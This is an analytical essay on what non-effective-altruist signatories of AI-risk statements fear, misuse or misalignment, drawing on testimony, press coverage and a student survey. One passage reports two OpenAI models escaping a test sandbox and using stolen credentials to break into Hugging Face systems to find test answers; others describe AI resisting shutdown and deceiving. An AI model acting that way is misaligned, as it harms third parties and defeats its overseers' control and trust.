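# Misuse and misalignment in the fears of AI-risk signatories outside effective altruism

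## What did the scientists sign, and who counts as outside effective altruism?

Since 2023, tens of thousands of people have signed public statements that warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). The signatories include Nobel laureates, former heads of state, the chief executives of AI companies and some of the most cited computer scientists alive. The best known statement is a single sentence from May 2023 about the risk of human extinction. People who worry that AI systems will escape human control often cite its signatories as proof that leading scientists share the worry.

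Many signatories may fear that AI systems will escape human control, but a scientist who expects terrorists to use AI to build a weapon could sign too, and her signature would look the same. Much of the early work on AI escaping control came from a fairly small network of people, many of them connected with effective altruism, and critics have dismissed the worry as that movement's pet concern. Support from scientists who have nothing to do with the movement would therefore carry extra weight. To judge how much of that support there is, we need to know what the signatories signed and who counts as an outsider.

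### The sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit whose director is the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published a statement signed by hundreds of scientists and public figures. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". TIME pointed out in its report on the launch that this is the entire text.

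Those 22 words leave open how AI would cause extinction. "From AI" covers both a system that kills people while pursuing its own goal and a person who uses AI to design a virus. The comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics show how large the danger is supposed to be, but not what would cause it. Governments could start a nuclear war on purpose or by accident, and most pandemics start unintentionally, though someone could start one deliberately.

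In a short preamble above the sentence, the Center explains that people find it hard to voice concern about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks", and that it kept the statement succinct to overcome this and open up discussion. It also wanted experts to see how many others took such risks seriously. The preamble refers to risks in the plural but describes none of them. Such a statement attracts signatures because it leaves so much out, but this also means we learn less from each signature about the signer's views.

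The signatories came from many fields. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. It also mentions professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and notes that no leader from Meta had signed. The Center checked each name by email or personal contact. Its website sorts the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes the climate scientist Alan Robock, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. A disarmament diplomat and a machine-learning researcher probably had different disasters in mind.

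In the press release, Hendrycks lists "malicious use" among the "immediate" risks, alongside misinformation and disempowerment, and then urges industry and governments to also confront the risk "that future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". Anyone who read only that passage could fairly conclude that the statement is about extinction caused by the AI systems themselves. But that passage is Hendrycks's interpretation, and the signatories signed only the sentence. A virologist who fears engineered pandemics could sign it in good conscience without agreeing with him about which risk belongs to the future.

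### Four kinds of harm

Sorting the signatories takes four terms, because everyday talk of "AI risk" runs them together.

*Misuse* is harm that a person or state intentionally causes using an AI system. For example, a terrorist group might get a chatbot to guide it step by step through producing a pathogen. The system does what the group wants, and the problem is the group and whoever gave it access.

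*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, as Nolan (2026) reported for the magazine Fortune in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The models reached the open internet through an unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's first account, they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that they were taking at the time. This was misalignment because nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in, but it would have been misuse if a criminal had ordered it. The damage to the victim may look the same in both cases, and the difference is whether a person wanted the harm.

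*Loss of control* is an outcome in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The Hugging Face break-in did not get that far, as far as OpenAI and Hugging Face could tell. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and OpenAI later shut down the research model involved. People would have lost control of that model if it had copied itself to servers that nobody could find or switch off. Misalignment is the usual route to loss of control, but a person could also cause it on purpose, for instance by releasing a system with orders to spread and resist shutdown. That would be misuse, so a scientist who says only that she fears "losing control" could mean either danger.

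*Structural harm* comes from the way AI changes society, rather than from an attacker or an out-of-control system. If companies automate most office work within a few years, millions of people could lose their livelihoods even if every machine works as its owner intended. Another example is the concentration of wealth and power in a handful of firms.

### What the other statements name

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technology, published a longer and blunter letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In the letter, dated 22 March, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories also asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels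 with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk "loss of control of our civilization".

In the terms above, the letter warns of structural harm and loss of control. Propaganda could count as misuse, since somebody usually wants it spread, but the letter describes machines spreading it. It does not mention bioweapons or cyberattacks. Its first footnote is just as mixed, citing books on machines that surpass their makers alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of the language models of its day. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute conceded that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". It also admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch, which is a reason to check the signatures as well as the motives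 behind them.

The same institute released a second appeal on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only once there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories above 50,000. Loss of control is the only danger the text itself points to, through the word "controllably".

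The statement is about control, but its announcement covers a wider range of dangers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that the institute's site dates to March 2026, lists economic displacement, lost freedoms, national security risks and possible extinction. It also quotes one of the most prominent signatories, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, who wants AI systems that cannot harm people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use".

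A month earlier, on 22 September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. It is the text that names misuse most openly, listing engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation and the manipulation of children. It also lists mass unemployment, which is a structural risk, and warns that AI systems have already behaved deceptively and that meaningful human control will become harder to keep. The launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), raises much the same mix of concerns.

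The organisers of the call tried to separate dangerous *uses* of AI from dangerous *behaviours*, which is close to the distinction between misuse and misalignment, but they did not do so cleanly. The questions and answers on their site list a ban on systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction under "behaviours", along with an item headed "cyber malicious use". This is presumably because a system must be capable of these things before anyone can ask it to do them. Still, since the organisers mixed the two categories, there is no reason to expect the signatories to have kept them apart.

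Employees of the leading AI companies published the most recent text, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They write that their employers may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The danger they name is again loss of control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day shows 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic, and 267 had withheld their names.

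Even the open letter from frontier lab employees seemed deliberately vague to readers who follow the field closely. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter because people could sign it "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". He also reprinted a complaint about the phrase "address emerging risks" from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Soares suspected that the public would think of models that hack other companies, while the signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee, cited both misuse and misalignment as reasons for signing.

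The five texts therefore differ in how much they reveal about a signatory's fears. Signing the superintelligence statement or *Pacing the Frontier* is some evidence that a person worries about control, because those texts mention little else. Signing the red lines call is consistent with almost any worry. The May 2023 sentence, which people cite most, gives the least information about causes.

### Who counts as outside effective altruism

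Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Philosophers at Oxford, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, helped start it around 2010. Members at first favoured cheap, well-tested measures such as malaria nets. Over the following decade, many came to think that preventing human extinction mattered even more, because so many future lives depended on it, and they turned to the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The movement has a career advice service, 80,000 Hours, as well as conferences, online forums and research groups. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

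Whether a scientist is outside effective altruism depends on three questions. The first is whether she calls herself an effective altruist. Her answer is the most direct evidence, but it has been less reliable since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most visible donors, and some people who share the movement's ideas have since had good reason to avoid its name.

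Here, a signatory counts as outside effective altruism if she neither identifies with the movement nor built her career in its organisations. Employment is harder to misrepresent than self-description, so someone who made a career at 80,000 Hours or on the staff of Open Philanthropy is an insider, whatever she calls herself. Giving talks at the movement's conferences does not make a university professor an insider.

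Funding is the third consideration, but it does not settle whether a scientist counts as outside effective altruism. Open Philanthropy has supported so much academic work on AI safety that excluding everyone who took its money would remove a large part of the field, including people who received one small grant for a technical project. A scientist's views may also be the reason for a grant as easily as the result of one. A grant is still worth recording next to the scientist's name, because a reader may reasonably trust her a little less as an independent witness.

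In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley about $5.6 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell's direction, and in 2021 it committed about $11.4 million more. That is a substantial tie, and the centre might hardly exist without it. Yet Russell had warned in print about machines more intelligent than people in 2014, two years before the first grant, so the money can explain the size of his research group but not why he began to worry.

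In Bengio's case, the funding came first. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million to the Montreal institute he founded, now called Mila, for AI safety research by him and several colleagues. He became a prominent voice on catastrophic risk only in 2023, so the grant seems unlikely to explain his change of mind. His tie to Open Philanthropy has since grown closer, because it was among the first donors to LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI.

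Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, has the weakest connection of the three. She received $330,000 in 2021 for work on adversarial robustness, the ability of AI models to withstand inputs that an attacker has designed to fool them. Her stronger financial interest is now in Meta, where she was a vice-president for AI research when she signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the hardest to classify. Open Philanthropy has supported both his work on protection against engineered pandemics and SecureBio, the non-profit he co-founded for the same purpose. His professorship puts him outside the movement on the employment question, but he has worked for years alongside people in it, on a problem they regard as one of their own.

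His case is also a reason not to assume that a scientist who talks about bioweapons is independent of effective altruism. Effective altruists worry about biological attacks as well as runaway machines. Biosecurity has been one of Open Philanthropy's main programmes for about a decade, and in 2017 it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a leading American institute on epidemics and biological attack. The same three questions therefore apply to a signatory who puts misuse first as to one who puts misalignment first.

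## How can a reader tell which danger a signatory fears most?

The May 2023 statement does not give a cause of extinction, so a reader has to learn what a signatory fears from what she has written or said elsewhere. Scientists rarely rank misuse against misalignment. More often they answer a senator's question, or write an essay about one danger and leave out the other. A few rules help a reader interpret these sources consistently.

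### Five classes

Each signatory goes into one of five classes:

- Misuse-first: she is on the record as ranking misuse above misalignment as a source of catastrophe.
- Misalignment-first: she ranks misalignment, or the loss of control it causes, above misuse.
- Both, without a ranking: she takes both dangers seriously and does not say which is greater.
- Neither: she worries mainly about structural harm or about harm that AI already does, or she rejects the talk of extinction.
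- No usable record: she has said nothing in public that shows why she signed, or nothing specific enough to place her.

The "neither" class makes sense because a person can evidently sign a statement about extinction without holding the belief that the signature seems to express. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who lectures at Harvard, may be an example. A commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Schneier had published "something like a retraction" on his blog. The commenter said he had noticed the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war when he signed, and had not focused on the word "extinction". This comment is poor evidence, and his class should depend on his own words.

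A signatory's silence about a danger is hard to interpret. If a biologist answers one question about bioweapons, we can't infer that she fears them more than misaligned AI, because nobody asked her about misaligned AI. But if she writes several times about AI catastrophe in general and discusses only bioweapons each time, it is fair to infer that she does.

### Soonest, worst or worked on

"She mainly fears bioweapons" can mean that she expects an AI-assisted biological attack before any other disaster, that she thinks it would be the worst disaster, or that she works on preventing it. The same person may expect one disaster first, think another would be the worst, and work on preventing a third, all at the same time.

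Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the May 2023 statement. On 25 July 2023 he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks included problems with bias, privacy and misinformation. In the medium term, which he put at two to three years, he expected that people could misuse AI for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. The long-term risks came from systems that act on their own and become hard to control. He wrote that, at the extreme, such a system could be "a threat to humanity as a whole".

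Of the catastrophes on his list, Amodei expected biological misuse soonest. He based this on a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. They found that current AI systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably", and he extrapolated that systems two or three years later might fill in all of them. The worst danger on his list was in the long-term group, the only one in which he mentioned a threat to all of humanity, and he said that the statement he had signed in May was about these long-term risks. Anthropic worked on both biological misuse and long-term risks. It had trained its models to refuse dangerous biology requests, and it was studying how models work internally, partly in the hope that this would "someday help with long-term risks".

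In his opening remarks, Amodei named all three groups but discussed only the medium-term one in any detail, and within it only the misuse of biology. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, quotes him as saying that the medium-term risks combine "imminence and severity". In writing, he added that long-term risks are too abstract and distant for lawmakers to address directly, so it may be best to practise on nearer ones. These reasons concern timing and what Congress could usefully do. He never said that biological misuse was the greater danger, so his emphasis on it in the opening remarks doesn't show that he feared it most. When the chair asked about countermeasures, he said that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two or three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that".

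A signatory's class depends on which danger she thinks would be worst. People cite the signatures as evidence that scientists fear AI systems themselves. A scientist supports that claim if she thinks misaligned AI is more dangerous in the end, even if she thinks bioweapons are more urgent. If the class depended on which danger would come first, nearly everyone would be misuse-first, because people can already misuse current systems, while the usual accounts of losing control involve much more capable ones.

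A person's job is also an unreliable guide, because scientists mostly work on what they trained for. Russell told the senators that most of his work over the previous decade had been on the problem of control, so he probably ranks that danger highly. But an expert on vaccines could work on pandemics all her life and still think something else is more likely to cause human extinction. Timing and work can support a classification, but they can't establish it on their own.

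"Worst" also has to take into account how likely the danger is. Almost anyone would agree that a machine that killed everybody would be worse than one that helped a terrorist kill a million people. A scientist who says so is misalignment-first only if she also regards the first machine as a real possibility.

Even with this rule, Amodei's testimony remains somewhat ambiguous. His long-term risks include people misusing highly autonomous systems, so a risk he calls "long-term" is not necessarily one of misalignment.

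### Which evidence counts most

A signatory's own writing ranks highest. She chooses the subject, she can add whatever qualifications she likes, and nobody cuts her answer short.

Testimony to a legislature comes next. It is usually complete, and a witness has good reason to be careful, particularly under oath, as all three witnesses were at the July 2023 hearing. However, the committee chooses the topic, and a witness may have a lot of help with the written testimony. Bengio thanked twenty people for their feedback on his, including Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement eight weeks earlier.

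Full interviews rank below testimony because the interviewer decides what to ask, although we can see the questions. For less famous signatories, an interview may be much of the available evidence. The day after the statement came out, Michigan Public (2023) carried an interview by the American broadcaster NPR with Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Press quotations rank last because a reporter may pick a single sentence from a two-hour conversation.

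The date of a statement also matters, because many of these scientists changed their minds quickly around 2023. Bengio told the senators that he used to expect human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now thought it could take between a few years and a couple of decades. His statements from 2021 would be a bad guide to why he signed in 2023, and those from 2023 may no longer reflect what he thinks. Each classification therefore uses the signatory's latest statement and records its date, unless that statement is a press quotation that conflicts with an earlier essay. In that case the classification uses the essay, because the reporter may have left out part of what the signatory thinks.

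### Bengio's testimony of July 2023

Bengio's written testimony is a good test of these rules because he discussed both dangers at length and readers have interpreted what he said at the hearing in quite different ways.

*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) begins with four factors that governments can influence and that determine how much harm an AI system can do. "Access" covers who can use powerful systems and under what rules. "Misalignment" concerns whether a system acts as its operators intend and in keeping with society's values. "Raw intellectual power" depends on a system's algorithms, computing resources and training data. "Scope of actions" is what the system can affect. Bengio noted that a system in charge of powerful weapons can do far more damage than one that runs a building's heating.

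A reader cannot tell from these factors which danger a signatory fears most. Limits on access mainly prevent misuse, though they also reduce the number of people who might build a misaligned system by accident. One factor concerns only misalignment. Greater intelligence and a wider scope of action make either danger worse.

Bengio then explained both dangers. He argued that an AI system's goals are separate from its competence at reaching them, so a very capable system can pursue a terrible goal just as well as a good one. A malicious user can exploit this by giving the system a bad goal, often in plain English. He mentioned that non-experts had already coaxed GPT-4 into giving advice on designing pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

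A well-meaning user has a different problem, which Bengio compared to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the contract's wording and still defeat its purpose. An AI system could likewise satisfy its goal as written and cause harm that its designers never wanted. On this account, misuse and misalignment are two ways a capable system can end up with the wrong goal.

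He went on to describe three scenarios that particularly worried him:

- Intended harm. Someone uses an AI system as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or a computer virus. Bengio wrote that this was already possible. In a more extreme future version, the system itself orders DNA over the internet and hires people who do not realise what they are helping to assemble.
- Unintended harm from a tool. An AI system for granting loans discriminates against people of colour because of its training data, or military officers in a nuclear crisis trust a flawed recommendation from a computer.
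- Loss of control. An AI system works out that it cannot achieve its goal if somebody turns it off, and so it resists. Bengio thought that this could happen within "as little as a few years".

The scenarios match the terms used here only roughly. Intended harm is misuse. The loan system does a kind of harm that already exists, and would count towards "neither" if it were someone's main concern. The nuclear example involves what Bengio called a "subtly misaligned system". In the third scenario, he noted, the human creator might give a system the goal of survival on purpose, which could make the result misuse. Bengio keeps that possibility in the abstract of a revised version of the testimony, where he refers to "intentional as well as unintended loss of control".

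Immediately after the three scenarios, Bengio wrote that he was "most concerned by the above", meaning all of them. In his conclusion, he gave one clause to malicious actors and then one to misaligned systems. If he had written nothing else, he would count as someone who fears both without ranking them.

The executive summary is less even-handed. In it he described possible catastrophes ranging from threats to democracy and national security to the creation of entities more capable than humans, with a potential loss of control over humankind's future. He then singled out one danger, warning that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against "loss of control to a misaligned AI", and asked for action on "this risk as well as others". An author uses a summary for the points a busy senator most needs to see, and he did not name bioweapons in this one.

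His opening remarks point the same way. He went from immediate risks like discrimination to growing ones like disinformation, and then to "even more concerning ones in the future like loss of control of superhuman AIs". This is the closest he came to an explicit ranking, but that sentence does not compare loss of control with an engineered pandemic. Disinformation is often misuse too, but it is a much smaller danger than a pandemic.

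Bengio's July 2023 testimony as a whole puts him in the misalignment-first group, though not by a wide margin. Like Amodei, he thought misuse would come sooner but treated loss of control as the graver danger. A stricter reader could reasonably put him under "both, without a ranking". His place in the final count does not depend on this testimony alone, because he submitted *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a Senate forum that December and has written a good deal since.

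The phrase "rogue AI" is not enough to show which danger a signatory fears most. At the hearing, Bengio spoke several times of defending humanity against a "rogue AI", which sounds like a clear reference to misalignment. But when Russell turned to the subject a few minutes later, he said "on rogue AI, right, the bad actors", and discussed how to stop malicious people from running dangerous software.

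### How the press reported the hearing

Most people who heard about the hearing did not read the testimony, but they may have seen The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023). Its opening paragraph describes a "trio" of AI leaders warning of serious harm within a few years, "such as rogue states or terrorists using the tech to create bioweapons". A reader who stopped there would conclude that all three witnesses feared misuse most.

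The rest of the article is more balanced. IBJ, a business newspaper in Indianapolis, reprinted the full text under the same headline. It attributes the bioweapons forecast to Amodei, while Bengio calls for research that would keep AI from "getting out of our control" and Russell explains why AI is harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies. The article also treats the hearing as a sign that the fear of AI escaping control had become mainstream. It contains no serious errors, but the headline and opening paragraph attribute one witness's chosen topic to all of them.

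Other reporters avoided this by leaving Bengio and Russell out. Bartz (2023) quoted Amodei and two senators in the Reuters report *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. The Washington Times (2023) also opened with bioweapons and quoted only Amodei among the witnesses, although its reporter fairly summarized his position, explaining that Amodei saw an existential risk in the long term and expected bioweapons knowledge to spread sooner.

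Al Jazeera later attributed the bioweapons warning to Bengio personally. In describing an interview with him, it wrote that he had testified to Congress, "warning that the frantic pace of AI development, in the wrong hands", could lead to biological weapons. The words "warning that the frantic pace of AI development" also appear in the Post's opening paragraph, so whoever wrote the description probably took them from there. Bengio discussed bioweapons in his testimony but did not single them out, so a reader who relied on Al Jazeera's description would put him in the wrong class.

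Direct quotations can also contain small changes. The Post quoted Bengio as saying that "the shorter timeline is more worrisome". According to the official record, he said that "the shorter timeframe, say, 5 years, is really worrisome", and then explained that people would need more time than that to prepare. The difference is harmless here, but a word like "more" can change how a reader classifies a signatory.

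Like journalists, the hearing's chair and an advocacy group each emphasized what interested them. The chair's own summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, starts with election security. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, commends the participants for their "substantive discussion of existential risks".

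During the hearing, Blumenthal remarked that all the witnesses had described superhuman AI in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. He said the idea made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", and that phrase turned a warning about misuse into one about AI out of control. He also said the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, and Bengio had to remind him that it might take a couple of decades.

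### The sixteen

Applying the rules means reading what each person has written, which is too slow to do for hundreds of signatories, so the sample here is sixteen people. All of them made their careers outside effective altruist organisations, though Kevin Esvelt is a borderline case. All are prominent enough, or have spoken often enough, that a search has a reasonable chance of finding their views.

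They also come from different fields and institutions. The sample includes specialists in computer security and a biologist who works on engineered pandemics, because a sample of only machine-learning professors might miss people who fear attackers more than machines. It includes both academics and company scientists, and two researchers from China.

| Signatory | Post on the May 2023 list | Reason for inclusion |
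|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | Turing Award winner, pioneer of deep learning |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal and Mila | Turing Award winner, pioneer of deep learning |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, UC Berkeley | Co-author of the standard AI textbook |
| Peter Norvig | Education fellow, Stanford | Co-author of the standard AI textbook |
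| Andrew Barto | Professor emeritus, University of Massachusetts | Co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| Martin Hellman | Professor emeritus, Stanford | Turing Award winner, cryptographer |
| Bruce Schneier | Lecturer, Harvard Kennedy School | Computer security |
| Dawn Song | Professor, UC Berkeley | Computer security |
| Kevin Esvelt | Associate professor of biology, MIT | Engineered pandemics |
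| Martin Rees | Professor of physics, Cambridge | Author on global catastrophes |
| Demis Hassabis | CEO, Google DeepMind | Head of a leading AI company |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer, Microsoft | Senior scientist at a large AI company |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Professor and dean, Tsinghua University | AI research in China |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI research in China |
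| Scott Aaronson | Professor, University of Texas at Austin | Computer scientist with a long-running blog |
| Scott Niekum | Associate professor, University of Massachusetts Amherst | Lab on safe and aligned robot learning |

All sixteen names appear on the fullest copy of the list that the Center for AI Safety has published. Hellman, Schneier, Esvelt and Rees are under "Other Notable Figures", and the other twelve are under "AI Scientists". A shortened version on the Center's website leaves out Schneier, Esvelt, Rees, Aaronson and Niekum, so someone who checked only that version could wrongly conclude that they never signed.

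This sample includes only people with public records, so it is not random. The most obvious bias is toward famous signatories, since reporters call Hinton and not an assistant professor two hundred names further down the list. People who speak publicly about AI risk probably also hold stronger views about it than people who only signed. Including security experts and a biologist makes misuse-first answers more likely, but Russell and Niekum work on keeping AI systems under control and seem likely to lean the other way, and it is hard to tell which effect is stronger. If half of the sixteen turned out to be misuse-first, we could not conclude that half of all the signatories are.

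## What did signatories of the 2023 pause letter say when asked?

In the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 pause letter what worried them. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. They released their paper that June.

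Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for an MIT class, and it was not peer reviewed. They acknowledge that their sample is small and biased. The 37 contributors were a tiny fraction of the letter's signatories, and they had chosen to answer a student's email. The direction of the bias is hard to judge. Signatories with more down-to-earth worries had good reason to explain themselves, because critics had mocked the letter as science fiction, but those terrified of extinction would probably have been glad to talk too.

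The quotations are fairly reliable, since every interviewee read and approved the students' account of his or her views. But the students picked short passages and arranged them by topic, so a reader can't see the whole conversation or tell which subject a person kept returning to. The study is weaker evidence of an individual's views than a full interview, but stronger than a newspaper quotation.

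### Why they signed

Many of the interviewees did not expect a pause, and many did not even want one. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to hurry regulators along or get the public's attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the pause never happened.

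James Koppel, who earned his doctorate at MIT and founded a training business for software engineers, thought the point of the letter was to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". That is a sensible way to run a campaign, but it makes the signatures harder to interpret, because people who sign a letter for its effect may not care much whether they agree with its text.

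In the most extreme case, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he disagreed with almost every line. He valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, including some from industry, said AI was too important to leave to the free market. None of the interviewees thought the market could be fully trusted with AI, and all of them thought companies were releasing powerful systems too fast.

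### The question about misuse and misalignment

The students also used two versions of a questionnaire, with 20 and 11 questions. In both, they asked respondents to rate the claim that "unintentionally misaligned AI is a greater concern than maliciously applied AI" from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

The answers would be the study's most direct evidence on whether signatories put misalignment or misuse first. However, the students published them only as a chart in the appendix, without a table of numbers, and we cannot read a reliable result from it. We therefore do not know how the answers split or how many people responded, and we cannot infer either from the interviews.

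The wording would have made the result hard to interpret in any case. A respondent who chose 3 might have thought the two dangers equally serious, had no opinion, or cared about neither. A "greater" concern could be one that will arrive sooner or one that will do more damage. "Misaligned AI" covers both a recommendation system that feeds people angry posts because anger keeps them scrolling and a machine that resists shutdown. A respondent worried about political polarization could therefore have answered 5 without expecting any AI system to escape control.

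### From phishing to extinction

Koppel comes closest to the popular image of a signatory. He worried most about existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, and thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humankind was reason enough to stop. He was probably thinking of systems out of control, though "existential risk" could also include misuse.

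Vardi dismissed this kind of talk, telling the students, "Doomsday is not upon us." He would not say whether it was coming, only that people now had to deal with "the clear and present danger". He expected phishing emails to become more numerous and more convincing, and wondered how many people would still recognise them. He also worried about political and economic polarisation, and about AI taking over white-collar and creative work.

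Phishing is misuse but far from catastrophic, and Vardi mostly feared harm that AI was already doing, which would put him in the "neither" class. But he also raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would be too strict a response to phishing alone. Perhaps he took the larger dangers more seriously than his remark about doomsday suggests.

Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT who works on machine learning, gave the clearest ranking. He was "most worried about the weaponization of this technology". He thought it almost certain that many countries would adapt AI models for war, and that an arms race would follow because the country with the most powerful AI would have an advantage. Isola had supported open-source software all his life, but he now found it uncomfortable even to think about whether developers should release such models openly.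 He said he would be more at ease if AI development took place only in research. Isola seems to have put misuse first, by states rather than terrorists, though "most worried" could still mean that he expected this danger soonest.

Benjamin Rosman, who studies robotics and machine learning at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, worried more about criminals. He pointed out that anyone with a short recording of a person's voice could clone it, then phone the person's family with a false kidnapping claim. His most extreme concern was "toxic agents that could kill large amounts of people". He cited an experiment in which researchers had used language models to synthesise ibuprofen, and feared that someone could make a far more dangerous substance the same way.

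Rosman's suggested remedies follow from this. He did not think the public needed access to the largest models, and he raised the possibility of forbidding developers to train models above a certain size on certain subjects. Both measures would mainly hinder a would-be attacker. But he also feared that mass unemployment would leave some people with no stake in society's success, which could end in violence. Misuse was prominent among his fears, but he did not say it was the greatest.

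The students' chapter on bad actors opens with Yu-Ting Kuo, a former vice-president at Microsoft. He regretted that his team, excited about an open-source facial recognition system in 2015, had not considered that government agencies might use it to harm citizens. Kuo had not signed the letter, so his regret about misuse is not evidence of what signatories feared.

### Worries that fit neither side

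Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Samuel Tenka, then a doctoral student at MIT, said AI was nowhere near human thinking but that in many jobs it only had to be good enough. He wrote and did mathematics, and felt "vaguely threatened". Alessandro Perilli, who had worked at the software company Red Hat on one of the world's largest automation projects, said this was the first time he had felt any risk to jobs like his own.

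Concentrated power came up often too. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states, and that everyone else was "just walking blindly into that situation". Perilli did not want office workers worldwide to rely on an AI system with the values of a few young American developers. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that content moderators in poorer countries look at disturbing material for low pay and without psychological support.

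These are structural harms, or harms AI companies were already causing. Misinformation, which several signatories considered one of the most urgent risks, is harder to classify because only some of it is deliberate. Language models produce falsehoods nobody asked for, and recommendation systems spread them because they attract attention. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, feared that people would lose the trust society depends on. That could happen even if nobody meant to deceive them.

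Winfield complained mainly about how companies build AI. "All of this is just bad engineering," he said, and he imagined what would happen if railway companies adopted Silicon Valley's motto of moving fast and breaking things. Almost all the signatories in the study shared this objection. It applies both to models that help criminals and to models that pursue the wrong goal, since careful testing might have caught either problem.

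Struckman and Kupiec traced nearly all these fears to one root problem, that nobody understands how the models work. They recounted that Stuart Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed its own goals, and Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." The students treated misalignment as part of this root problem and bad actors as one of its effects, so they did not present the two as competing dangers in their chapters.

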